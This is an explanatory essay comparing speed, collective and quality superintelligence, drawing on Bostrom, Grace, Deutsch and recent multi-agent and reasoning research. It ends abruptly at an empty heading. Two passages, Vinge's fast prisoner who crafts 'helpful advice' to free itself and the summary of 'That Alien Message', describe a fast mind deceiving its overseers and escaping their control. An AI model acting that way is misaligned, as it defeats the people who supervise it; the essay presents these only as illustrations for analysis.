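# Speed, collective and quality superintelligence as distinct sources of power

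## What are speed, collective and quality superintelligence?

A superintelligence is a mind or system that far outperforms the best human minds across a wide range of intellectual work. In *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2014) divided superintelligence into three forms. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing person or system. A quality superintelligence reasons far better than any person can. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's (2014) notes for an online reading group on the book, compares the three forms to the ways a baker can improve, by baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones.

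A good mathematician who would need three years to prove a theorem could prove it in a little over a day by thinking a thousand times faster, but would still go down the same dead ends. A thousand ordinary mathematicians might also finish early, but how early depends on the theorem. If the proof splits into a thousand separate cases, each of them can take one. If each step depends on the one before, most of them have to wait, and the main benefit of having so many is that they can try different approaches at once. A single better mathematician might need neither the extra speed nor the colleagues, because she finds the key idea, which the others might not have found in thirty years.

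### Speed

Bostrom defines a speed superintelligence as a system that can do everything a human intellect can do, but "much faster", by which he means several orders of magnitude faster. His example is a whole brain emulation, a computer model of a human brain detailed enough to think as the brain does, running on fast hardware. At ten thousand times human speed, it could read a book in seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times human speed, it could do a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day.

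The arithmetic is roughly right. Four hours at ten thousand times human speed is equivalent to about four and a half years, and eight hours at a million times human speed to a little over nine hundred. This assumes a thesis that needs only reading, thinking and writing, since a laboratory experiment would run no faster than before. Bostrom recognises this limit. He writes that a fast mind would see a dropped teacup drift towards the carpet for several hours, though a one-metre fall would seem to take nearer an hour and a quarter. He expects such a mind to prefer working with digital objects.

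### Collective

Bostrom defines a collective superintelligence as a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform "any current cognitive system" across a wide range of general domains. He concedes that this concept is less clear-cut than speed superintelligence. But it is more familiar, because nobody has met a human-level mind that runs at a very different speed, while we have all dealt with firms, governments and research communities and have some sense of which jobs they do well. Such groups do best on problems that people can split into parts, solve in parallel and check separately. For example, different engineers can work on different components of a space shuttle, and different staff can run different branches of a hamburger chain.

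The threshold for collective superintelligence is high enough that neither a 50% rise in world population nor a better format for academic conferences would reach it. It is also set relative to the early twenty-first century. World population has grown at least a thousandfold since the Pleistocene, so by Pleistocene standards, present-day humanity may already be close to a collective superintelligence.

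To illustrate what would count as collective superintelligence today, Bostrom imagines MegaEarth, a planet with the present Earth's communication and coordination technology but a million times its population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and new ideas appear very quickly. Both the rate and the link between more geniuses and more discoveries are assumptions. One commenter under *Superintelligence 5* objected that the world now has perhaps a thousand times as many composers as in Mozart's time, and better-trained ones, but not a thousand Mozarts. Others replied that earlier generations had already made the easier discoveries. Neither side had evidence to settle the question, and MegaEarth is best read as an illustration of the definition.

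Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), did not count companies or the scientific community as superintelligences. His 2014 definition does not require a collective superintelligence to be wise. A large, well-coordinated body of knowledge workers could invent most kinds of technology and run most kinds of business, and still neglect some danger that destroys it.

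### Quality

A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom calls this notion murky too, and it is especially hard to describe because nobody has any experience of intelligence above the top of the human range. He therefore explains it through two comparisons drawn from lower levels of intelligence.

Bostrom illustrates quality superintelligence partly by comparing humans with other animals. Other animals lack complex language, make few or no tools, and plan ahead only to a very limited extent. Smaller brains do not explain this, since a sperm whale's brain is about five times the size of a human's. A lack of social life or training does not explain it either, since ants live in large, well-ordered societies, and chimpanzees remain far behind people even after intensive training by humans. Small, isolated bands of hunter-gatherers,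 on the other hand, have many of the distinctively human abilities in full. Bostrom concludes that much of the difference lies in specific features of the human brain. A quality superintelligence would surpass human intelligence by at least as much as human intelligence surpasses that of elephants, dolphins or chimpanzees.

The other comparison is with people who have a narrow deficit. Someone with congenital amusia cannot hum or recognise a simple tune, yet may be normal in most other respects. Musical ability therefore seems to depend on dedicated circuitry as well as general brainpower. Humans presumably did not evolve every possible circuit of this kind, so another kind of mind might have talents that no human has.

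The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge had separated speed from quality two decades earlier. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that merely thinks fast. He argued that such a mind could still be dangerous, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the guards would have years of private time to devise "helpful advice" that happened to set the prisoner free. "Strong superhumanity" would involve more than speeding up a human-equivalent mind. To illustrate the difference, Vinge asked whether a dog's mind running at very high speed would reach any human insight in a thousand years of dog life. He clearly expected the answer no, though he added that a dog's mind "cleverly rewired" before the speed-up might be different. Vinge had no separate category for collectives, but he listed large computer networks, together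 with their users, among the things that might one day "wake up" as a superhuman intelligence.

The dog and whale examples are good evidence that intelligence depends on more than speed and numbers. They are weaker evidence about what lies above the human level, because they only compare humans with less capable minds. They are compatible with some possible mind being as far above people as people are above dogs, but also with people having crossed a threshold, such as language or abstract reasoning, after which further improvements matter less.

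"Quality" is a vague term, which makes it hard for researchers to apply. In *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2018) proposed keeping AI systems safe by capping their hardware. They reasoned that a limit on operations per second would rule out speed superintelligence, but that a system held to human speed could still be qualitatively superintelligent. This applies Bostrom's distinction correctly. They then wrote that ten gigabytes of storage would be enough to make a system qualitatively superintelligent, because it could hold a copy of Wikipedia. But a copy of Wikipedia adds to what a system can look up, while Bostrom's examples are all about what a mind can understand.

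### Direct and indirect reach

Bostrom distinguishes two senses of what a form of superintelligence could do. Its *direct reach* covers the tasks it can do with its current abilities, and its *indirect reach* covers those it could do after first building the abilities or tools it lacks. For example, an unaided person would die before finishing the multiplication of two numbers of a million digits each, so the task is outside that person's direct reach. People in general have it within their indirect reach because they were able to build computers.

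Bostrom holds that all three forms have the same indirect reach, since each could in time create the others. He adds that present-day humanity has it too if people can eventually build any form of superintelligence. In practice, they differ in how long this would take. He thinks there may be no definite ranking of the three forms' direct reach, because it depends on how fast the fast mind is or how large the collective is. Other things being equal, he expects speed to help most with long series of sequential steps, and a collective to help most with tasks that divide into parts or need many different skills and perspectives. He considers quality superintelligence "in some vague sense" the most capable form, because it could solve problems that are for all practical purposes beyond the direct reach of the others.

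Reach matters most where systems or their owners compete. In that context, Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead in technology and other means large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Whether a lead is decisive depends on the period. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology sufficient for world domination in the year 1000 might not be sufficient today.

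### Why digital minds could have all three advantages

An emulated brain is an example of speed superintelligence, a planet of geniuses of collective superintelligence, and a mind beyond human understanding of quality superintelligence. Bostrom treats them together because software could, in principle, have all three advantages at once.

The case for speed superintelligence is that computer components are much faster than the brain's. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs about two billion cycles a second, ten million times as many. Signals travel along nerves at no more than 120 metres a second, while computers can exchange signals at the speed of light. These ratios do not translate directly into speed of thought. Trazzi and Yampolskiy note that clock speed alone is a poor guide to a processor's performance, and that the brain does far more of its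 work in parallel than a processor does.

Exact copying helps a collective. Human parents cannot hand over what they have learned, and every child starts from nothing. A program can be up and running in as many copies as there are computers to hold it, each with the full skills and memories of the original. Bostrom adds that a "copy clan" with a common goal would avoid much of the friction that slows human organisations, and that its members could pool what each had learned in the past hour. (He makes an exception for early brain emulations, whose memories would not be in any standard format.)

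Memory and editable software matter mainly for quality superintelligence. People can hold only about four or five items in mind at a time, and a machine with a larger working memory might see at once relationships that people must work out piece by piece. Programmers can also change a program, test the result and undo the change, which nobody can do with a living brain.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives a similar list and observes that these advantages grow as computers improve. Current AI systems already have some of them. They can take in several books in the few seconds that Bostrom's imaginary emulation needed to read one. The study also mentions a disadvantage of digital computers, which is that the analogue computation in biological brains could in principle use less energy.

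### How high the bar stands

Bostrom left readers to interpret "vastly" and "much" sensibly. Genewein and colleagues are more specific, using *artificial general intelligence* (AGI) for a system about as capable as the median person on most cognitive tasks and *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) for a far more capable one. On virtually every kind of task, an ASI must reliably outperform groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem. It should also need no more than about a tenth of the time. A group of that size is comparable to an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. A program that excels only at the board game Go is not an ASI, however far it surpasses every human player. A system that matches human experts in every field without exceeding them falls between AGI and ASI.

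The imaginary experts can use only the technology of 2010. Without this condition, people with enough time and modern tools could match any machine by first building a superintelligence and then giving it the problem. In Bostrom's terms, the condition removes most of the experts' indirect reach from the comparison.

The test therefore compares a machine with a group of people, whereas Bostrom's general definition of superintelligence uses the best individual human minds. Genewein and colleagues chose the stricter comparison partly to avoid separating individuals from groups, since a single AI system may consist of millions of instances running at once. They also credit the human group with the best result it could achieve, whether through one brilliant member or a team of ideal size. A machine could pass by any mixture of speed, numbers and better reasoning. Only the requirement to finish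 in a tenth of the time is specific to one of these, speed.

### Terms for AI systems

In existing AI, a *model* is the program that developers produce through training, in essence a very large set of numbers. A *copy*, or instance, is one running process of a model, and many copies can run at once. An *agent* is a copy that works towards a goal over many steps, using tools such as a computer. A thousand agents may therefore all be copies of the same model, with the same skills and blind spots.

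Language models read and write text in *tokens*, each about three quarters of an English word. A model that reasons before it answers does so largely by writing tokens, so the number it writes per second is a rough measure of how fast it thinks. *Training compute* is the computation developers use to make a model. *Inference compute* is the computation used to run it, which increases with the number of copies and the length of their reasoning.

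Work is *serial* when each step depends on earlier steps, and *parallel* when the steps can be done at the same time. One copy of an AI writing a proof works serially, because each line depends on earlier lines, while a thousand copies can work in parallel if each takes a separate case of the theorem.

Copies can also each attempt the whole theorem, but then someone or something has to pick out a successful attempt. A *verifier* is a reliable check that scores a proposed solution. For software it may be a suite of tests, and for mathematics a proof checker, a program that examines every step of a proof written in a formal language. *Best-of-N* means making N independent attempts and keeping the one the verifier scores highest. If a single attempt at the theorem has a 1% chance of succeeding, a hundred independent attempts have a 63% chance of including at least one correct proof. Without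 a verifier, a mathematician would have to read through the hundred candidates to find a correct one.

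## Are the three forms really different?

Several writers argue that three forms are too many. On one view, a collective is only a way of being faster or better. On another, quality is only speed, since anyone with enough paper and time can work through any computation. Others hold that all intelligence, including an individual's, is collective. Measurement is also a problem, because nobody can say what "ten times better" means.

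### One fast mind in place of many

Katja Grace, in *Superintelligence 5*, treats a collective as a way to be faster or to do better things. She lists three disadvantages of a group compared with a fast mind: someone has to split the task into parts that can be done in parallel, the members lose more effort to communication, and no single member works as fast as the fast mind would. She concludes that a comparable speed intelligence can do anything a collective can, at least as well.

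A fast enough mind can imitate any schedule of work and conversation a group might follow, as long as it can store what each member would know. Suppose a thousand people each spend a day on one case of a proof. A mind that thinks a thousand times faster can spend 86 seconds on each case and finish all of them the same day. If two of the people would have compared notes at noon, the fast mind can finish both mornings' work by then and compare the notes itself.

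A thousand people cannot always match one mind that runs a thousand times faster. If a proof has a thousand steps, each taking a person a day and depending on the one before, the fast mind finishes in a day. The thousand people need a thousand days, because only one of them can work at a time. More generally, let a task contain W days of human work in total, and let its longest chain of dependent steps take D days. A mind at N times human speed needs W/N days. N people need at least W/N days and at least D days, so they can match the fast mind only if D is no longer than W/N.

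Real organisations fit this picture. Grace observes that companies and governments move slowly compared with the people in them. When someone steals chewing gum from a Target shop, an employee can react as quickly as any individual would, but the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures.

Grace also raises a counterexample to her own argument. Groups often contain people with different knowledge and approaches, so they get more productive thinking done than one person could. She replies that a single fast system could also take different approaches at different times. Her reply is good where the fast mind can learn what the members know, since ten years of study from books would take less than four days at a thousand times human speed. But it is poor where one member has evidence that the others cannot get.

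Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) makes the condition precise in *PACE*. If the members' private evidence carries no information about the answer beyond what they all share, no conversation between them can add any. Suppose instead that three agents each see one coin toss, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. Any one or two tosses reveal nothing about the answer, but all three together settle it. The theorem assumes perfect reasoners, whereas real models can improve by thinking longer about evidence they already have, and discussion is one way to do that. Separate evidence doesn't guarantee a gain either. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi gave each agent only part of the evidence, the debating agents did worse than random guessing among the four options.

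Copies of a single AI model are the purest test of Grace's argument, since they all know the same things. In *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, Xu and colleagues (2026) had one agent play every role in a team by turns. They proved that the result must be the same under certain conditions, including that tools always return the same result for the same input, because the same model receives the same text at each step. They then tested this with GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, on six public benchmarks of coding, mathematics and question answering. The single agent equalled or slightly beat the team on all six with the paper's own team designs, but did worse on four, by up to 3.7 points, with designs from an older method. It was usually cheaper, because it did not have to reread shared material for every role.

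However, one model cannot play the part of a different model, which is Grace's counterexample again. On a reading test called DROP, a mixed team of GPT-4o mini and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku scored 85.5, compared with 83.1 for the best all-GPT-4o mini team and 87.5 for the best all-Haiku team. The mixed team was therefore no better than the all-Haiku team, though Xu and colleagues caution that they had not optimised the mixed team well.

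Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems*, give a reason to expect teams of agents to do worse than a single agent. An agent bases its messages on what it has read and worked out, so they cannot contain more information about the answer than that, and they usually contain less. Tran and Kiela gave single agents and teams the same total number of thinking tokens on questions that require several linked facts. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0% correct across four models and two benchmarks, and the best team design, a debate, averaged 38.0%. With 100 tokens, which left little room for reasoning in either case, the debate led 37.0% to 29.0%. Tran and Kiela also expect teams to catch up where a single agent makes poor use of a long or confusing text.

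Grace's argument therefore holds for minds with the same knowledge, but the fast mind it compares with a group may not be available. An employer can hire a thousand people but cannot make one person think a thousand times faster. An AI developer with a thousand times the hardware can run a thousand copies, but usually cannot speed up one copy by nearly as much. A collective is weaker than a fast mind, but it deserves its own category because it is often the one people can build.

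### A person with pencil and paper

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols one at a time according to fixed rules. Given enough time and memory, it can compute anything that any other computer can. A person can follow the same rules by hand, as Bostrom acknowledges in a note to his book. One participant in *Superintelligence 5* therefore asked whether a quality superintelligence would be anything more than a very fast human.

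The physicist David Deutsch defends a bolder version in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). The astrophysicist Martin Rees had suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if we lack only speed or memory, computers can supply them, just as pencil and paper have done for centuries. He thinks that claiming no such aid could help amounts to saying that the world cannot be explained, which he likens to an appeal to the supernatural. In his view, people can already understand anything that can be explained, and an AI could understand no more.

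In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, David Deutsch applied this to specialised brain circuits, which Bostrom had used as evidence for quality superintelligence. Deutsch argued that such a circuit is itself a kind of computer, so an artificial device could send the same signals, and a person born without the circuit could have the device fitted.

But being able to follow steps doesn't mean being able to find them. Another participant in *Superintelligence 5* imagined giving a monkey an extremely fast universal computer. The monkey would know it wanted bananas but have no idea how to use the computer to get them. Similarly, a child could beat a grandmaster by patiently working through a chess program by hand, but the skill would be in the program, which the child could not have written.

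In principle, a person could find the right program by trying every possible one. A program of only 1,000 bits, about a line and a half of text, is one of roughly 10^301 possibilities. A machine that had tested a trillion trillion of them every second since the Big Bang would have tried about 10^41 by now.

Even with the right program, the work may take too long. A language model with 30 billion parameters (the numbers that make it up) performs roughly 60 billion arithmetic operations to produce each token. A person doing one operation a second, without sleep or mistakes, would need about 1,900 years to produce one.

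Deutsch accepts that time matters. He told Patel that some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through a set of cities, would take longer than the age of the universe to solve. But he argues that people could use whatever technology made another mind faster, which puts the task within their indirect reach. Bostrom agrees that the three forms are equal in indirect reach, but quality is a matter of direct reach.

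Deutsch guessed that an ape's brain could run a human mind if someone could make the intricate changes needed in its neurons. If so, apes lack mainly the right program, and a better program on similar hardware is a clear case of higher quality. It is still an open question whether any program could be as far above the human one as the human one is above the ape's. Deutsch thinks none could, but his pencil-and-paper argument doesn't show this, because it works only once someone has found the steps to follow.

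### Intelligence as a social product

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, reject the idea that a single mind will raise itself to superintelligence. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation. Primate intelligence grew with the size of the group, language let knowledge build up over generations, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions plan further ahead than any of their members. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand what the accounting system did for the economy. They describe "human scale" intelligence as already a property of groups and expect future gains to come from societies of people and AI agents.

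This history weakens Bostrom's argument that isolated bands of hunter-gatherers owe their abilities to their brains. Such bands also inherit knowledge from many earlier generations, as he concedes in a footnote. But trained chimpanzees gain little from the human culture around them. A collective needs members who can learn from it, so the history supports a role for both individual brains and groups.

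For AI, Evans and colleagues rely on an experiment that two of them helped to run. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) gave the same 8,262 problems in logic, mathematics, science and other subjects to two models that reason at length before answering, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and to four ordinary chat models. They used another model to search the written reasoning for signs of conversation, such as questions followed by answers, changes of viewpoint and open disagreement. DeepSeek-R1's reasoning was 34.5 percentage points more likely to contain questions and answers than that of DeepSeek-V3, a chat model built on the same base, and 21.3 points more likely to contain a change of viewpoint. Both figures account for the greater length of DeepSeek-R1's reasoning.

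To test whether the conversational style helps, the researchers altered a smaller model derived from DeepSeek-R1. They found a pattern in its internal activity that accompanies expressions of surprise, such as "Oh!", and strengthened it while the model worked on 1,024 Countdown puzzles, in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Accuracy rose from 27.1% to 54.8%. When they pushed the pattern the other way, it fell to 23.8%.

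They also trained two models of about three billion parameters each on Countdown. One, Qwen-2.5-3B, began to question and contradict itself more often, although the training rewarded only correct answers and the right format. In another comparison, they first trained each model on worked solutions written as either dialogues or monologues. After 40 steps of further training, Qwen reached about 38% accuracy with dialogues and 28% with monologues. The other model, Llama-3.2-3B, reached 40% with dialogues and 18% with monologues after 150 steps.

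These results are good evidence that arguing with oneself can improve reasoning, at least in small models on simple tasks. They are weaker evidence for the broader claim by Evans and colleagues that conversation "causally accounts for" the advantage of reasoning models on hard problems. The direct interventions used models of three to eight billion parameters, mostly on number puzzles. For the large models, the link to accuracy comes from a statistical analysis of their outputs. A Qwen model that had seen no worked solutions eventually caught up with the one that had studied dialogues. Strengthening the surprise pattern also made the model check its results about six more times per puzzle, but a single careful reasoner would check its results too. During training, Qwen hardly increased its attempts to reconcile conflicting views, which a productive group would need to do.

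The experiment also doesn't show that quality superintelligence is a kind of collective superintelligence. One copy of one model produced all the "voices", one token at a time, with no private evidence and no parallel work. This is close to Grace's reply that one system could take varied approaches at different times. Kim and colleagues take no position on whether the model simulates a group or a single mind imagining one. Either way, the model reasons better without additional copies.

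### Ten times faster, but not ten times better

"Ten times faster" clearly means that the same mental work takes a tenth of the time. "Ten times as many" is clear as a count of members, but not as a measure of what they achieve. In Grace's example, a person sped up tenfold would find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, while ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one. She sees no obvious way even to define a tenfold improvement in quality, because a mind can improve in several respects.

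Test scores do not show how many times more intelligent one system is than another. If one system answers 90% of questions correctly and another 99%, the second gives 1.1 times as many right answers and a tenth as many wrong ones. Neither ratio is the ratio of their intelligence. IQ has the same problem. It measures where a person stands relative to other people, so a score of 140 does not mean twice the intelligence of a score of 70.

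The lack of a multiplier makes quality hard to measure, but does not make it unreal. Geologists rank minerals by which scratches which, and the ranking is useful even though it does not show how much harder one mineral is than another. Minds are harder to rank, because one may be better at proofs and another at diplomacy. One can still ask, for each task, how much extra time or how many extra copies a weaker system would need to match a stronger one. The factor may be three for one task and a million for another, and for some tasks no feasible amount of either may be enough.

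### A working test for each form

Speed is the easiest form to recognise. A system that has only become faster finishes all purely mental tasks sooner by the same factor, and its answers are no better than the slower system would have given with more time. Running the same AI model on faster chips is an example. Letting a model write ten times as many tokens before it answers also counts as a gain in speed, since a model ten times as fast could write them in the original time.

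The test for a collective is to add members without making any of them better or faster, then compare the group with a single member allowed at least as much total thinking. Without that allowance, the group may win only because it thought more. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reviewed published experiments and found 123 comparisons in which a team of AI agents beat a single answer from one model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the single model could also make several attempts and take a vote. Independent attempts are themselves a simple collective, so the lost advantage was the benefit of communication between agents.

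Quality is the advantage that remains when two systems have the same speed, number of copies and amount of thinking. A participant in *Superintelligence 5* suggested looking for a sign of quality in tasks that suddenly become much quicker while others barely change. For example, a simple way to sort a list is to compare every item with every other. A better method needs about three times fewer comparisons for ten names, but 50,000 times fewer for a million. A faster processor would not produce such uneven gains. Extra copies might, because some tasks are easier to divide than others, so the number of copies has to stay fixed. Stronger evidence is a task that the better system solves and the weaker one still fails after far more time and many more attempts. Even this only shows that the weaker system fails within the time and attempts it was given.

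## What does thinking faster make possible?

*Subjective time* is clock time multiplied by how much faster than a person a mind thinks. At 1,000 times human speed, a subjective year takes 8.8 hours, and a working year of 2,000 hours takes two. A one-second pause in a conversation would give such a mind about 17 minutes to consider its answer. While its human colleagues slept for eight hours, it would have eleven months to work. In that time it could learn a new field from the literature, or write a large program, find the flaws in its design and rewrite it.

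To a mind running a thousand times faster, everything outside it would seem to slow down by the same factor. A program that runs for ten minutes would seem to take a week, and a chemical test that takes a day would seem to take nearly three years. Even the mind's computer would seem slow, since a 3-gigahertz processor would complete three million cycles per subjective second, fewer than the 1981 IBM PC completed each second. *Superintelligence 5* notes that a fast mind might cope partly by being very small.

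### Amdahl's law

The cost of these waits follows from Amdahl's law. The computer engineer Gene Amdahl made the argument behind it in 1967, about computers with many processors, but it applies to any task that speeds up only in part. Suppose a task takes one unit of time. A share f of it is thinking, which becomes s times faster, and the remaining 1 − f takes as long as before. The thinking now takes f/s, so the whole task takes (1 − f) + f/s. The overall speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

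S = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

However large s becomes, S stays below 1/(1 − f).

A researcher might spend 90 days of a 100-day project thinking and 10 waiting for experiments. If she thinks 100 times faster, the thinking takes 0.9 days, but the waiting still takes 10, so the project takes 10.9 days. She is about 9 times faster overall and now spends 92% of her time waiting. If she had spent only one of the original 100 days waiting, she would be about 50 times faster.

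| Share of original time spent waiting | Thinking 10 times faster | Thinking 100 times faster | Thinking 1,000 times faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |

Current AI agents spend much of their time waiting for tools, such as web searches or test programs, to return results. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026), tools took 54–73% of the time, so even an infinitely fast model would have completed the same steps only 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), which included the start-up of the agent's software in the total time, reasoning took 40–45%, which limits the speedup to 1.7 to 1.8 times. Waiting took less time in *SPORK* (2026), at 16–37% on three sets of tasks, mostly web searches and database queries, so the limit there is between 2.7 and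 about 6 times.

A few long waits account for most of the delay. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) recorded about 430,000 tool calls from the everyday work of 43 developers. Only 4% of the calls lasted more than a minute, but they made up 85% of the time spent on tools. Many of these long calls run programs that a faster computer could finish sooner, so the limits above are not permanent. Other delays are harder to shorten. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) gives the example of drug discovery, where clinical trials would still take years even if an AI designed the perfect drug in seconds.

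Amdahl's law assumes that the task stays the same. Liang mentions a counterpoint, Gustafson's law, which says that people with more computing power often take on more work instead of finishing the old work sooner. The researcher in the example waits 10 days, which is 1,000 days of subjective time for her. She could use that time to run other projects or to think much harder about which experiment to do next.

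Forecasters of AI research disagree about how much this helps. *AI 2027*, a scenario that a group of forecasters published in 2025, estimates that superintelligent AI would speed up AI research 2,000-fold. The essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* objects that such a large speedup requires almost every research activity to get faster. The forecasters argued that even if running experiments took half of all research time and got no faster, progress could more than double if AI chose much better experiments. This is correct, but the gain beyond a factor of two comes from better judgement, and speed contributes to it only to the extent that longer thought improves the choice of experiments. The essayist later conceded in the comments that the objection rested mainly on a misreading of how many activities the forecasters' milestones already covered.

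The running time of experiments seems to be the main obstacle in AI research, since most of the AI researchers interviewed for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* named it as the main constraint. *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* suggests judging the effect of speed by considering the reverse case, an AI laboratory with the same total computing power as today's but fewer researchers and much less time. Anyone who expects this laboratory to achieve far less should also expect one with many, much faster researchers to achieve far more.

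### Problems that need one step after another

Some work takes so many dependent steps that extra workers can hardly shorten it. Finding the last output of a network of a million logic gates seems to be work of this kind. Each gate outputs 0 or 1 depending on the outputs of earlier gates. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and nobody knows a way for helpers to skip far ahead in every such network. Adding up a million numbers, by contrast, is easy to share. Half a million helpers can each add one pair, half of them can then add the results in pairs, and after 20 rounds only the total is left.

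Computer scientists call this the circuit value problem and have shown that it is *P-complete*. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, such as its square. A problem in P is P-complete if one can efficiently translate every other problem in P into it. A fast parallel method for the circuit value problem would therefore yield one for every problem in P. Most researchers believe no such method exists, but nobody has proved it.

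*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) applies this theory to AI. It calls a problem parallel if layers of simple gates can solve it, with the number of gates growing no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size and the number of layers no faster than a fixed power of the size's logarithm. Any other problem is *inherently serial*. The paper hypothesizes that many important tasks, including physical simulation, planning and mathematical reasoning, are inherently serial, so more parallel computation alone will not be enough.

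Some problems have to be solved step by step. Several people could fill in different blanks of an easy Sudoku at once, but in a hard one each blank depends on others. Predicting a physical system can also require sequential steps. Colliding billiard balls can be arranged to carry out any computation, so predicting where they end up is, in general, as serial as computation itself.

The theory also explains why language models reason better when they write their reasoning down. A model passes each token through a fixed number of layers, so a single pass allows only a fixed number of steps that depend on one another, however wide the layers are. Each token the model writes starts another pass that can build on the earlier ones. This written reasoning is called a *chain of thought*, and a faster model can produce a longer one in the same time.

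Liu, Preechakul and colleagues point out that their theory concerns the hardest cases of a problem, and most cases that arise in practice may be easier. They add that an approximate answer may be good enough, and a parallel method may find one. Their argument about mathematics is looser than the one about billiard balls. They treat a school problem as a network of sums to do in order, but a real school problem has only a handful of steps, so a theory about how difficulty grows with size reveals little about it. A better method can also remove steps. An astronomer who knows the formula for an orbit can calculate where a planet will be in ten years without tracing every day in between. Only a faster mind can finish much sooner when no such shortcut exists.

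### One long chain or many short ones

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025), in *Let Me Think!*, found a task on which it can take exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. The model receives a randomly ordered list of links between numbered points. The points form two separate networks of the same shape, and the model must decide which of two destinations is in the same network as the starting point.

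The first theorem covers an extreme case for transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, with a limited number of layers and limited numerical precision. A single chain can solve every such puzzle if its length may grow as a fixed power of the number of points. If the chains have a constant length, a majority vote does hardly better than a coin toss on large puzzles, even when the number of chains grows as any fixed power of the number of points. The proof relies on another standard but unproved belief, that circuits with a fixed number of layers cannot solve everything that a computer with very little memory can.

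The exponential gap comes from a second result, for a simplified solver that can look only at the neighbours of points it has already reached. Each network is a string of d junctions, with two routes from each junction to the next, one twice as long as the other. The solver cannot tell the routes apart in advance, so it picks the long one about half the time and on average covers one and a half times the shortest distance. With a budget somewhat above twice the shortest distance, it almost always succeeds. With a budget clearly below one and a half times that distance, it has to pick the short route unusually often, and its advantage over a coin toss shrinks exponentially as d grows. The number of short attempts needed for a reliable majority vote therefore grows exponentially.

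Small models behaved much as the theorem predicts. On five-stage puzzles, a four-layer model that had learned to explore and backtrack from dead ends found a valid route every time. A model trained only on examples of shortest routes never did, and a random explorer would find the shortest route once in 768 attempts. Three larger reasoning models, each with about 32 billion parameters, needed roughly a thousand tokens to do better than guessing. When their reasoning was shorter than that, extra attempts barely helped.

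However, this task is not inherently serial in the sense used by Liu, Preechakul and colleagues. Helpers who pool their findings can work out which points are two links apart, then four, then eight, and so cover a path of a thousand links in ten rounds. The short chains fail because none of them can use what the others have found. The theorem shows that a long chain beats isolated attempts, but does not compare it with a team that shares its progress. Mirtaheri and colleagues add that the best mix of chain length and number of attempts may vary by task, and that once the chains are long enough, adding attempts helps more than lengthening them further.

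On ordinary test questions, longer chains have a mixed record. Liu, Preechakul and colleagues cite experiments on four mathematics benchmarks in which longer chains beat majority votes that used the same number of tokens. But *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) compared several chains that the same model had written for the same question, and the shortest were correct more often than the longest, by up to 34.5 percentage points. The two findings are compatible because the researchers controlled the length only in the first case. In the second, the model may have written more when its reasoning had gone wrong.

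### *That Alien Message*

*That Alien Message*, a 2008 short story by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, illustrates the power of speed. Stars begin to flicker, sending one bit per second, and after a month and a half people on Earth have received a single picture. Ten years later a second one starts to arrive. From a handful of such pictures, people work out the physics of the senders' universe and eventually conclude that their own world is a simulation running on a computer there. They pretend to be stupid, learn the senders' psychology, talk their way onto the senders' internet and trick someone there into mixing the ingredients for tiny self-assembling machines. All this takes half a billion years on Earth but only three days for the senders, who never suspect anything, because people on Earth think about 60 billion times faster.

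The story is persuasive because each step needs no magical insight, only what able people might do if they had centuries to plan every reply. But the people on Earth also have talent and numbers on their side. Their average IQ is 140 on our scale, one in a thousand is a potential Einstein, and almost the entire brainpower of the planet works on the message. Later, nine "supergeniuses" at a time run the Earth, all of them clones known to work well together. Yudkowsky ends by crediting Earth's people with being both smarter and faster than the senders. So the story is no reason to think that one ordinary person with half a billion years would get as far.

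Yudkowsky's story also illustrates how thought depends on evidence. His own moral is that people extract far less from their observations than they could, and extra thinking time would help with that. But after studying the first picture for ten years, Earth's scientists still have two rival theories. The first 128 bits of the second picture, which take about two minutes to arrive, are strong evidence against one of them.

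### Repeating a mistake faster

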